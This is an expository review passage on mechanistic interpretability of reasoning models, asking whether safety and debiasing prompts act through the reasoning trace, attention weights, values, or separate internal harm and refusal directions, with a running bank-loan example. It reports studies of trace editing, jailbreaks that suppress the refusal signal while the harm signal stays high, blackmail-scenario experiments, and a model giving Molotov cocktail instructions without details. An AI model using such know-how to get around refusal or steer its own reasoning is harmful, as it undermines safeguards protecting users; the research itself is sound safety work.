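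It isn't obvious where to cut the trace. Cutting just before it states its conclusion removes the most obvious problem, but the earlier text may already have settled the answer. Okcu and colleagues repeatedly interrupted the reasoning in the maze and forced the model to choose a move. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the text clearly stated the chosen move, the preference had almost always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

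A good argument should make one answer more likely before the conclusion, so an early preference is not necessarily a flaw in the experiment. The experimenter can cut the reasoning trace at many points, as Macar and colleagues did for hints, and check whether the answer's probability changes sharply at a sentence such as "the applicant is likely to repay". A sharp change there would suggest that the trace affects the answer mainly by stating a verdict.

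Researchers could also use the bank to test reasons and verdicts separately. One set of traces would omit every sentence that states or implies a recommendation, and another would keep only those sentences. If the verdicts alone change the answer as much as the complete traces do, the experiment gives no evidence that the reasons matter. Small differences would be hard to interpret because the edited traces would be less natural than the originals.

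### When a model decides to refuse

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi also examined when models decide whether to refuse. They gave four open reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. For each request they generated five reasoning traces, then five answers from each trace. They scored every answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. If a model had always decided before it began to reason, its answers to a request would vary no more between traces than within one trace.

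In all four models, the answers varied much less once the trace was fixed. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003. The objection to the frozen loan traces applies here too, because a trace can end by stating that the model must refuse. The comparison still shows that different traces for the same request can lead to different outcomes. There were also many requests that a model refused every time, which fits Ri and colleagues' finding that refusals are often predictable from the start of the trace.

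To find out how early the trace settles the outcome, the researchers selected 32 requests per model whose outcome depended strongly on the trace. They kept the first sentence of each trace, then the first two, and so on, and let the model finish ten times from each point. The first sentence often settled the outcome in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate a larger one's reasoning, while the outcome became fixed more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B.

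One request was for instructions on identity theft. When the small model's trace began by noting that someone was asking how to commit it, the model refused in all 15 attempts. When the trace began with the model trying to figure out how someone might commit it, the model almost always complied. The same openings had similar effects in another model trained on the same teacher's reasoning. This may be because the second opening presents the request as the model's own question rather than another person's, although another opening of that kind mostly led to refusal.

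A safety prompt could change refusals just by changing this first sentence. Swapping whole traces would then show a large routed effect even if the rest of the reasoning contributed almost nothing. Swapping only the opening sentences would test for this. The gradual pattern in GPT-OSS-20B is more consistent with deliberation, and its developers trained it to reason about safety rules. But the two models also differ in size, and the 32 requests were chosen because the trace mattered, so they don't show how often it matters in general.

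The end of the trace can matter too. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in poorly aligned reasoning models, an internal refusal signal stays high during the reasoning and drops sharply at the end, but that it drops little or not at all in better-aligned models. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, conclude that the trace and the internal states jointly carry refusal.

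### Editing a verdict and editing a reason

Swaps replace all or a large part of a reasoning trace. Smaller edits can show which parts of the trace matter, but their results differ widely, apparently because some edits give the model an answer while others change only a reason for an answer.

Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the model's reasoning in the maze, stating that another look at the map showed its second choice was correct. When the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.70, it switched to the suggested move every time. Even when that probability was at least 0.95, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the content of the sentence mattered. But the added sentence included no argument for the suggested move, and the researchers made the model choose a move immediately afterwards.

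Without that demand, models may recover from an inserted objection. In the blackmail scenarios of Macar and colleagues, handwritten objections changed the plan in the text around the insertion in 64.7% of cases, compared with 67.4% for objections the model had generated itself. But the handwritten objections had little effect on the final behaviour, so the models often seem to have reacted to the inserted sentence and then returned to their original plan.

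Models don't always follow even an explicit instruction in the reasoning trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* inserted a thought into DeepSeek-R1's trace saying to leave an obvious candidate off a list. The model still included the candidate in 26.4% of lists when the thought gave a hateful reason and 43.6% when it gave a mild one. The hateful thoughts were also worded more forcefully, with "must" instead of "should" and some text in capitals, which could explain the difference better than the reasons themselves.

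Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, edited reasons in a more controlled way, using tasks in which a fixed rule derives the answer from an intermediate text. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking a list of statements true or false and adding up the points. If the experimenter changes one mark, there is exactly one correct new grade. The 12 models often gave answers that matched their own lists or calculations but failed to update those answers when the experimenters edited the lists or calculations.

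How often the answer follows edited reasoning depends on the task, as the results for the largest model, Qwen3-235B, show. In grading, its answer matched its intermediate text in 83% of cases before the edit, and in 70% both before and after the edit. When it predicted the output of a short computer program, the figures were 74% and 16%. The model could work out the output from the code, so it had less need for the edited steps. Ignoring a false step may be sensible, but it means that a person who edits the reasoning can't rely on the answer to change accordingly.

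On some tasks, larger models rely more on their written steps than smaller models do. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) found this by altering one of the intermediate arrangements in puzzles where four letters change places up to 24 times. Each step in these puzzles builds on the previous arrangement, whereas a model predicting a program's output may find it easier to start again from the code.

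Somov and colleagues also found that models adjusted more reliably to edits that introduced an error than to edits that corrected one. The corrected cases were ones the model had already got wrong, so they were probably harder. Most of the failures disappeared when the model passed the list to an external tool that calculated the answer, so some must have come from difficulty applying the rule rather than from not using the edited text.

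The bank could do the same by having the model fill in a checklist about the finances and ordinary software calculate the recommendation from it. If a loan officer corrected an entry, the software would always use the correction. Nationality could then no longer affect the recommendation directly, but it could still affect how the model fills in the checklist. *Do models say what they learn?* describes an earlier experiment in which a model had to summarise an applicant without mentioning nationality and then decide from the summary alone. During training, it learned to write favourable summaries for one nationality and unfavourable ones for the other.

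### What the CoT Mediation Index adds

All these experiments treat the trace as text. The CoT Mediation Index, from *Bypassing the Rationale*, is based on activation patching at the trace's tokens, separately for each layer. The researchers patch in states from a run without the reasoning, and compare the drop in the log-probability of a reference answer with the drop from patching an equal number of random tokens outside the trace:

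- Index = (drop from trace tokens − drop from control tokens) ÷ (drop from trace tokens + drop from control tokens)

They set negative values to zero. If replacing the trace states lowers the log-probability by 0.9 and the control lowers it by 0.3, the index is 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 0.5. The control is useful because almost any interference with a model's internal states can damage its answer. But the index doesn't measure the size of the effect, since drops of 0.09 and 0.03 would also give 0.5.

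On questions that require several facts, the reasoning model Phi-4-mini-reasoning had an index of 0.082, averaged across its layers, compared with 0.0065 for the much larger phi-4. The effect was usually concentrated in a few layers, which lowers the average. On school mathematics problems, the index for DialoGPT-large, an old chat model, ranged from 0 to 0.87. The researchers suggest that models rely more on the reasoning when a problem requires more calculation.

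These figures are weak evidence of how models use their own traces. For the factual questions, the "reasoning" consisted of facts and other material supplied with the dataset, followed by a request to think step by step. In a test on common misconceptions, it was only that request. The near-zero results on that test are unsurprising because the model had no argument to use. The main comparison also covered only 20 questions per model.

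A low index is ambiguous even with a proper trace. A model may take the information it needs from the trace in early layers and hold it at other tokens, so that replacing the trace states in later layers has no effect. The researchers acknowledge this. Qwen3-8B had an average index of only 0.0014, but inserted thoughts strongly influenced the same model's answers in the list experiment. The tasks were different, but the index clearly doesn't show that Qwen3-8B ignores what it writes.

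The index could still help the bank if the bank applied it to traces the model wrote about real loan files. The bank could calculate it with and without the safety prompt, and report the two drops as well as their ratio. If the prompt made the answer depend more on the states at sentences about income and debt, and less on the states at sentences that only repeat the instruction, that would be some evidence that the prompt changed how the model used its reasoning.

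## Measuring attention and intervening on it

Replacing the internal states at a trace can show that the answer depends on them, but not whether a safety prompt changed where the model gets its information or what information is there. An experimenter can look for this difference in the attention heads, which move information between tokens.

### What an attention head computes

Each head converts every token's internal state into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The current token's query and the keys of the tokens so far determine how much the head takes from each token, and the values are what it takes. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, give the standard formulas for the last token before the answer:

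- Score of a token = (query · key) ÷ √d
- Weight on a token = e^score ÷ sum of e^score over all tokens
- Output of the head = sum of weight × value over all tokens

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the query and the key and adding up the results. d is the number of entries in each. The weights sum to 1, so a head that gives one token more weight must give others less.

An attention head's output is a sum over tokens, so an experimenter can split it by token. Zeng and colleagues use this to calculate how much each token adds, through each head, to the model's score for a particular next word. A token's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by a number that measures how strongly its value vector favours that word. The calculation covers only the head's direct effect on the score, not what later layers do with its output.

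### Separating the weights from the values

Suppose a head draws on only two pieces of text, an instruction and a user's request. The experimenter runs the request once with a safety prompt and once with a neutral prompt of equal length, since a longer prompt would by itself spread the weights more thinly. In these invented figures, the contributions show how much each text would push toward refusal if it had all the weight:

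| | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on instruction | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Weight on request | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Contribution of instruction's value | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Contribution of request's value | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Output toward refusal | 0.28 | 1.10 |

The output rises by 0.82. To find out why, the experimenter changes the weights and the values separately:

- New weights, old values: 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, a rise of 0.24
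- Old weights, new values: 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65, a rise of 0.37

The remaining 0.21 appears only when the weights and the values both change. Because of this interaction, the weights have no single share of the effect, as with prompts and traces. Changing the weights adds 0.24 (29% of the total) with the old values and 0.45 (55%) with the new ones.

The request's contribution rises from 0.2 to 0.5 although its wording is the same, which is possible only if the safety prompt comes before the request. The bank could therefore compare the effect of placing its instruction before the loan file with the effect of placing it after. The difference would roughly show how much of the instruction's effect comes from changing how the model processes the file, although a prompt's position can matter for other reasons too.

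The split between attention weights and values does not match the difference between attending and deliberating. A head's weights can shift because earlier layers have compared the applicant's income and debts, and a value can change just because it now carries a copy of the instruction.

### What a heat map leaves out

Researchers often display attention as a heat map, a grid in which darker cells stand for larger weights. In the example, the map would show attention to the instruction quadrupling. It would look the same if the values had stayed constant and the output had risen by only 0.24, or even if the model had become less inclined to refuse. For example, with constant contributions of 0.2 from the instruction and 1.0 from the request, the same shift in weights would lower the output from 0.92 to 0.68. If only the values had changed, the map would not change.

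Researchers have long disputed whether attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019) found that very different weights could produce identical predictions, according to the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that this did not fully refute attention as an explanation. A simple example suggests how both could be right. If the instruction and the request both had a value of 0.5, a head's weighted average of the two would be 0.5 however it divided its attention between them. The actual weights would still be part of how the model reached that result.

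The review also describes experiments by Serrano and Smith (2019), in which removing tokens with large attention weights often had little effect, while removing tokens with small weights sometimes caused complete failure. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. The last stretch of the prompt, just before the reply, accounted for only 6 to 8% of the attention to the request's true topic, but for most of the causal effect in a model with seven billion parameters.

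Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested directly whether more attention changes behaviour. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in four small models, which raised the average weight on those tokens by 16 to 24%. The change had no effect on GPT-2 or the smaller of two Llama models, possibly harmed the larger one, and had mixed effects on OPT-1.3B that roughly cancelled out. Inserting commas at clause boundaries, however, improved predictions. They conclude that these tokens matter because of the information in their internal states, and that the amount of attention they receive matters little.

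The null result is weaker than it looks, because Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens but looked for changes in behaviour at 40 to 90 tokens.

Their measurements also suggest a problem with heat maps of safety prompts. Models tend to give a lot of weight to the start of the input, whatever it contains. In Llama 3.2 1B, the weight on the first token was more than three times the average weight on a token only five positions back. System prompts usually come first, so part of the attention they receive may be unrelated to their content. The neutral prompt of equal length controls for this.

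### Strengthening attention to an instruction

If safety prompts often fail because the model attends to them too little, strengthening attention to the prompt should help. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, added a constant to the attention scores of all the instruction's tokens in every head and layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct. This multiplies the instruction's attention weight relative to the rest of the input. For example, a factor of 6 would raise the instruction's weight from 0.1 to 0.4 and lower the weight of the rest from 0.9 to 0.6.

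| Type of task | Success with instruction only | Success with boosted attention |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing an emotion | 69.3% | 88.0% |
| Adopting an AI persona | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| Answering questions | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Avoiding toxic text | 64.0% | 62.0% |

The boost helped the model act out a mood or a character, but it did not help with toxicity, the task in the table most like following a safety prompt. The toxicity results have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a modest benefit is possible.

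Too much attention to an instruction can make a model neglect the task. Guardieiro and colleagues also tested SpotLight, an earlier method that guarantees the instruction a minimum share of the attention. They told the model to sound sad and asked how it would define art. With a minimum of 20%, it gave a mournful definition, but with 40% it described its sadness and never answered the question. A bank that forced its model to attend to the fairness instruction might similarly get recommendations that take less account of the applicant's finances.

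Zeng and colleagues tried to strengthen instructions by changing the values instead. In their tests, the system prompt conflicted with the user's request; for example, one asked for English and the other for French. They looked for attention heads where the user's instruction contributed more than the system's to the most likely next word. In those heads, they multiplied the values at the system's instruction by 3.5 and those at the user's by 0.25. Across three models, compliance with the system prompt rose from 4–18% to 70–92%. A comparable method that changed the attention weights reached 58–79% and did worse in every setting.

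This is not evidence that safety prompts work mainly through values. Zeng and colleagues point out that multiplying a token's value by 3.5 has the same effect on the head's output as multiplying its weight by 3.5 without reducing the other weights. Both methods therefore change how much of the instruction's information gets through, whereas a differently worded prompt would change the information itself.

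The researchers also added a sentence to the system prompt saying that the model must always follow the constraint. The heads that favoured the user's instruction stayed almost the same. This fits the two smaller models, whose compliance stayed below 19%. It fits less well with Llama 3.1 70B, where the extra sentence raised compliance from 4.9% to 31.7% in one setting.

Both kinds of intervention can also produce misleading safety scores. Zeng and colleagues found that extreme changes to the values sometimes raised safety test scores because the output degenerated into nonsense, which did not carry out the harmful requests.

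### Blocking attention to an instruction

Blocking attention is a more direct test of whether the model needs an instruction at a particular point. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) sets the attention weights from the answer's tokens to the problem's tokens to zero in every layer and head. The model writes its trace normally but then has to answer without attending to the problem itself.

After attention to the problem is blocked, the problem still influences the answer, and not only through the words of the trace. The internal states at the trace's tokens formed while the model could still attend to the problem, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they retain information from it. Blocking attention also gave better accuracy than deleting the problem and having the model process the trace again without it, which suggests that the answer benefits from the retained information. The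 method improved measures of faithfulness by an average of 37% over the best alternatives, but it combines the block with special training, so this figure does not show the effect of the block alone.

For a debiasing prompt, the bank could block attention to the instruction from one part of the text at a time:

| Tokens that cannot attend to the instruction | What it means if the instruction's effect disappears |
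|---|---|
| The loan file | The instruction works by changing how the model processes the file |
| The reasoning trace | The model needs the instruction while it writes |
| The answer | The model takes the instruction directly into account when it answers |

For this test, the instruction has to come before the file. The bank would also have to block a neutral text of equal length, because blocking the instruction shifts its attention weight to other tokens. Blocking an entire head would be too crude if that head also carries information the model needs, as seems to happen with anchoring.

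### A safety instruction inside the trace

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) tries to make an instruction more influential in a different way, by writing it into the model's reasoning. When the trace began with "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant", three open reasoning models refused over 40 percentage points more of the unsafe requests in XSTest than they did with no safety instruction. When the prompt already contained a safety reminder, adding the sentence to the reasoning of the largest model, R1-Qwen-32B, raised refusals of unsafe requests by about 30 points, and the model still answered about 97% of the harmless requests.

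The sentence and the reminder had different wording, and the model now had two instructions instead of one, so position may not explain the whole gain. Moving the same sentence within the trace gave a cleaner comparison. With the reminder in the prompt and the sentence at the start of the trace, the model refused about 70% of unsafe requests and answered about 96% of harmless ones. When the sentence came later, it refused about 50% and answered about 98%. These rounded rates give a d′ of about 2.3 and a threshold c of 0.6 for the early position, and a d′ of about 2.1 and a c of 1.0 for the later positions. The early position therefore seems to have increased the model's tendency to refuse more than its ability to tell unsafe requests from harmless ones.

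The researchers argue that a safety sentence works better in the reasoning trace than in the prompt because tokens in the trace attend mostly to each other, so a safety instruction in the prompt has little influence. Their evidence is a comparison of final-layer attention maps from R1-Qwen-14B for one request, about how people made a Molotov cocktail. When the prompt included "You are a safe assistant", the model gave instructions for making one, and its later reasoning attended little to that sentence. When the trace began with "I am a safe assistant", the model refused, and the sentence received much more attention.

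However, distance could produce the same pattern. The trace that began with the safety sentence was only a few sentences long, so all of it was close to that sentence, whereas the other trace went on for paragraphs. In three small models, Dangal and Shakya found that the average attention weight on a token 50 positions back was 79 to 90% lower than on a token five positions back. One of the traces is also a refusal, which might refer back to a safety sentence even if something else caused the refusal. The final layer may show little of what happened in earlier layers, where information from the instruction could already have moved to other tokens.

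The safety sentence could also have worked by starting the trace in a particular direction. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi found that the first sentence of a trace often determined whether a small reasoning model refused. To test the attention explanation, researchers could replace the safety sentence with a neutral one of equal length and, in separate runs, keep the safety sentence but block attention to it at different points in the trace. If the model still refuses when only the first few words of the trace can attend to the safety sentence, continued attention to it is unnecessary for refusal.

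Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested an attention pattern by intervening on it in *When Thinking Backfires*. They identified heads in Qwen3-4B that, when the model answered without reasoning, attended strongly to the empty space left for a reasoning trace. Removing these heads reduced an internal signal of refusal more than removing random heads did. This is better evidence than an attention map alone, though the experiment measured the internal signal, not how often the model refused.

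### When the test changes what it measures

Editing a trace can itself change a model's attention. In *Schrödinger’s CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) at Brown University showed this with three-digit addition. GPT-OSS-20B worked in fixed written steps. For 111 + 435, it first added 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5. The researchers changed a digit so that the middle step read 611 + 30, and checked whether the model continued with 641. Averaged across the steps, the model gave the result that followed from the altered number only 39.3% of the time.

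On its own, this would suggest that the model often ignores its written steps. The researchers suspected that it was reacting to the error, so they repeated the test for the middle step with frozen attention. They recorded the attention weights from 20 other addition problems and imposed them on the altered traces, while the values could still change:

| Attention weights | Result follows the altered number |
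|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Frozen, from other traces with an altered digit | 14.7% |
| Frozen, from traces without alterations | 73.3% |

Freezing alone cannot explain the increase, because weights from altered traces did not produce it. The altered digit apparently made the model shift its attention and get the answer another way, perhaps from the numbers in the original question. When the researchers let the model continue writing after an alteration, it explicitly corrected the error in roughly 70% of cases, which also suggests that it had detected the change.

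The ordinary editing test therefore probably understates how much the model normally relies on this step. Experiments that swap prompts and traces could also understate reliance, if a model uses a trace less when it conflicts with the prompt. But 73.3% may not be the true degree of reliance either, because it comes from combining normal attention with an abnormal number, which the model would never do by itself. The task is also easy enough that the model may be able to solve it without written steps, which it might not be able to do when assessing a complicated loan file.

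Freezing attention could also separate a safety prompt's effect on attention weights from its effect on values. The bank would record the weights under a neutral instruction of equal length, impose them on a run with the debiasing instruction, and see how much of the change in the recommendation remained. This corresponds to the "old weights, new values" line of the worked example, but for the whole model. The two inputs must line up token by token, which is feasible for a standard loan form but much harder for traces the model writes freely. As in the addition experiment, the bank would also need a control for the effect of freezing itself.

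### Queries, keys and values in self-debiasing

In *I Can Debias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of attention that help a model avoid stereotypes. They studied two Llama models and a Mistral model, each with seven or eight billion parameters. They compared cases where a model gave a stereotyped answer with cases where it did not, and selected neurons that responded consistently within each group but differently between the groups. In this study, a neuron is one column of the matrices that produce queries, keys and values.

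The selected neurons made up less than 2% of each model's parameters. Switching them off reduced accuracy from 67–76% to 2–5% on BBQ questions whose text doesn't give enough information to determine the answer. Switching off random neurons reduced accuracy by only about a tenth.

Zhang and colleagues report that self-debiasing neurons cluster in the query and value matrices of later layers. But these models have four times as many query neurons as key or value neurons, which changes the picture:

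| Type of neuron | Share of all candidates | Share of self-debiasing neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 67% | 46–50% |
| Key | 17% | 22–23% |
| Value | 17% | 29–32% |

Value neurons were selected at the highest rate and query neurons at the lowest, with a value neuron 2.3 to 2.8 times as likely to be selected as a query neuron. But query and key neurons together make up about 70% of those selected, and queries and keys determine the attention weights, so the results don't show that self-debiasing works only by changing what the model takes from each token. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that matching queries with keys activates stereotyped associations, which the value neurons then counteract. Testing this would require switching off each type of neuron separately.

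It is also unclear how specific these neurons are to bias. Switching them off lowered accuracy on other tasks by an average of 32.7%. On the open questions, accuracy was below 5%, compared with about 33% for choosing at random among the three options, so the models had almost stopped choosing "can't answer", the correct option. The neurons may therefore help a model recognise that a text doesn't settle a question, whether or not the question involves a social group. This would also explain why neurons identified from questions about gender affected the answers about every other group. Testing the models on open questions about neutral subjects, such as which of two parcels arrived first, would help show whether the neurons have this general role or are specific to bias.

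The study tested a debiasing prompt but did not examine how it affects these neurons. Asking the models to answer again without relying on stereotypes raised accuracy on BBQ from 66.6% to 90.3% in Llama 3 8B, but only from 70.9% to 73.3% in Mistral 7B. Researchers could repeat this test in Llama, first with the value neurons switched off and then with the query and key neurons switched off, using both open questions and questions that the text answers.

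## How safety prompts move internal representations of harm and refusal

Switching off neurons can show which ones a safety prompt's effect depends on, but not what information they carry. Researchers have come closer to that information by using a model's internal states to estimate how strongly it represents a request as harmful and, separately, how likely it is to refuse. A safety prompt could change either of these, or the connection between them.

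### Directions, probes, steering and patching

An experimenter can find a direction for harmfulness by averaging a model's internal states over many harmful requests and subtracting the average over many harmless ones. Suppose each state had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The harmfulness direction would be (2, 0). A new request with the state (2.5, 4) would have a harm score of 2.5, its position along that direction, which is closer to the harmful average's score of 3 than to the harmless average's score of 1. Real states have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. Petrova and Burden's persona axis is also a direction.

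A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's internal states, such as whether a request is harmful. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. For this reason, *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) uses its probe only to pick candidate neurons, then changes each one to see whether refusals become less likely.

Steering adds a direction to a model's internal states while it runs, to test whether that direction affects refusal. If adding the harmfulness direction makes the model refuse to give a soup recipe, the direction can influence refusal. But adding a large amount of it may put the model in a state that no real request would produce, and the result doesn't fully explain ordinary refusals.

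Activation patching uses internal states that the model produced in a different run. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces one internal state with the corresponding state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that state was enough to change the answer. According to *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), the results depend on which prompts the experimenter compares, how large a piece they replace and how they measure the effect.

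### Recognising harm or refusing more

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) were the first to put the question in this form, in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*. They considered two hypotheses. One was that models fail to recognise harmful queries and safety prompts help them recognise the harm. The other was that models recognise the harm but answer anyway, and safety prompts make them more likely to refuse.

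The researchers used GPT-3.5 to generate harmful and harmless queries in matching form, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge, and selected 100 of each. They gave these queries to eight open chat models, each with about seven billion parameters, with no safety prompt and with each of three safety prompts. For each query, they recorded the top-layer internal state at the last token before the answer, then plotted these states in the two dimensions along which the states varied most.

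Even without a safety prompt, a straight line could separate most harmful queries from most harmless ones in the model's internal representations. Adding safety prompts did not visibly widen the separation. The prompts moved both kinds of query in similar directions, usually toward the region where the model refused more often. Zheng and colleagues therefore rejected the hypothesis that safety prompts help the model recognize harmful queries, and accepted the hypothesis that they make it more likely to refuse in general.

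Their table of responses is less uniform. These are the results for four of the models with the longest prompt, which comes from Llama 2. Discrimination (d′) is calculated here from the published rates, with 0.5% in place of zero because d′ is otherwise infinite:

| Model | Harmful queries answered | Harmless queries refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 | 21% → 5% | 1% → 8% | 3.13 → 3.05 |
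| CodeLlama Instruct | 4% → 1% | 6% → 20% | 3.31 → 3.17 |
| Orca 2 | 54% → 2% | 0% → 4% | 2.48 → 3.80 |
| OpenChat 3.5-1210 | 58% → 3% | 0% → 1% | 2.37 → 4.21 |

The results for Vicuna and CodeLlama fit a threshold shift almost exactly, but those for OpenChat do not. If OpenChat's d′ had stayed at 2.37, the same drop in harmful answers would have raised refusals of harmless queries to about 31%, but they rose to only 1%. Its refusals distinguished harmful from harmless queries better, although its internal representations of the two did not move visibly further apart.

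One explanation is that OpenChat already distinguished the two kinds of query, but the distinction had little effect on whether it answered. The safety prompt may have strengthened that effect. This would also fit a result in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024), where a system prompt alone made a base model with no safety training refuse harmful queries. The plots offer some support too, since the movement toward refusal was especially clear for harmful queries.

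The measurements are too coarse to establish this. Measured d′ rose in all five models that had refused no harmless queries at first, and in none of the other three. But d′ is hardest to measure in those five, because zero refusals could mean a true rate of 0.5% or a far lower one. A pure threshold shift would explain OpenChat's figures if the model had originally refused about one harmless query in 200,000. A rate that low may not be unrealistic for harmless questions such as those about sturdy bridges, especially since the researchers had removed any harmless query that GPT-3.5 refused.

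The scoring also differed between harmful and harmless queries. A response to a harmful query counted as a refusal if a safety classifier judged it safe, while a response to a harmless query counted only if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot". A prompt that led the model to give more safe, partial help with harmful queries would therefore appear to improve its ability to tell harmful queries from harmless ones. A line already separated most of the two kinds of query in the plots, so any improvement would have been hard to see by eye.

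Zheng and colleagues also trained safety prompts by adjusting the numbers that represent their tokens rather than rewording them. A refusal objective moved harmful queries toward refusal and harmless ones away from it, while a recognition objective sharpened the distinction between the two kinds of query. With prompts trained on both objectives, the models answered an average of 1.6% of harmful requests on a separate test, compared with 9.8% under the original prompt. The figure was 1.8% without the recognition objective and 7.8% without the refusal objective.

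Better recognition alone therefore helped little. But the refusal objective also required the model to treat harmful and harmless queries differently, so it trained the connection between harm and refusal as well as the tendency to refuse. Refusals of new harmless queries fell from 7.1% to 2.0%, which a general push toward refusal could not have caused. It's unclear whether an ordinary sentence could do the same. The words closest to the trained prompts were mostly the original text.

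### Separate directions for harm and refusal

The last token before the answer may be the wrong place to measure whether a model recognizes harm. In a chat model's input, formatting tokens after the user's request mark the end of the user's turn. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the internal states at the last token of the request with those at the last formatting token, where Zheng and colleagues had measured. Removing the formatting tokens cut Llama 3 8B's refusals of harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%, which suggests that much of the decision to refuse forms at those tokens.

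At the end of the request, the model's internal states for harmful requests it mistakenly answered mostly resembled those for other harmful requests, and its states for harmless requests it mistakenly refused mostly resembled those for other harmless ones. At the last formatting token, the states instead grouped by whether the model refused. Zheng and colleagues may therefore have measured mainly refusal, in which case their plots are weak evidence of whether safety prompts improve recognition of harm.

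Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the last formatting token. Steering made Llama 3 refuse as many as 94% of harmless requests with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. These refusals could not show that the two directions represented different things, so the researchers designed a test in which perceived harm and refusal should lead to opposite replies.

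In one experiment, a model received a request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, followed by a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. Steering the model's internal representations toward harmfulness changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", as if the model now classified the request as harmful. Steering toward refusal generally left the reply at "No". With harmful requests, steering away from harmfulness changed "Certainly" to "No", but steering away from refusal did not.

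However, a refusal might also begin with "No", so steering toward refusal could have made the model favour that word even if it also raised the perceived harm. Zhao and colleagues got similar results with other versions of the question, and *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) provides a clearer contrast in reasoning models. On a classification task, steering against compliance produced "I cannot assist", while steering against perceived harmfulness produced "it is safe". The steering directions came from two pairs of contrasting system prompts, one for compliance and one for perceived harmfulness, so at least some prompts seem able to affect the two separately.

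Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a model's refusals, reduced the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed high. Persuasive rewordings sometimes lowered the harm signal too. A safety prompt might likewise raise one signal without the other, but the experiments did not test one.

The separation between the harm and refusal directions also appears in other models. *HARC* (2026) found it in five model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions differed most in the late layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compared the internal change that accompanies refusal with the direction for harm in a multilingual model. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed between -0.10 and 0.10 at every layer.

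Separate directions can still influence each other, in ways that vary between models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, copied increasingly large parts of the moral information in OLMo-3 7B's internal states between matched requests. The model's moral judgments changed more as the copied part grew, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about what a single harm direction produced. About three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral information. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal seemed to depend on broader moral content. The main experiment used only 42 pairs of requests, but it suggests that a model can represent much more about why a request is wrong than it uses when it refuses.

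### An experiment with both directions

With these two directions, an experimenter can test what a safety prompt changes:

1. Run each request after the safety prompt and after a neutral prompt of equal length.
2. Measure the harm score at the end of the request and the refusal score at the last token before the answer.
3. Run the safety prompt again, but set the harm score back to its value under the neutral prompt. Do the same separately for the refusal score.
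4. Under each prompt, add a fixed amount to the harm score and see how much the refusal score changes.

The third step changes only one component of the internal state. If the direction has length 1, then:

- Patched state = state with safety prompt + (neutral score − safety score) × direction

A simple model shows what to expect. Suppose the refusal score equals a general push plus a link multiplied by the harm score. Under the neutral prompt, the push is 0 and the link is 0.5, and harmless and harmful requests have harm scores of 0 and 2. Three safety prompts could then raise the refusal score of harmful requests from 1 to 2 in different ways:

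| What the prompt changes | Harm score, harmless / harmful | Refusal score, harmless / harmful | Harmful request's refusal score with old harm score | Change in refusal score when harm score rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (neutral prompt) | 0 / 2 | 0 / 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Recognition: harmful score doubles | 0 / 4 | 0 / 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Push: rises to 1 | 0 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Link: rises to 1 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 | 2 | 1 |

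Better recognition of harm and a stronger link between recognition and refusal have the same effect on refusals. Both would raise d′ in a test of outputs, so a higher d′ can't prove that a model has become better at recognising harm. Only the internal measurements distinguish the two. A stronger link is arguably also a change in deliberation, since the model gives more weight to information it already had.

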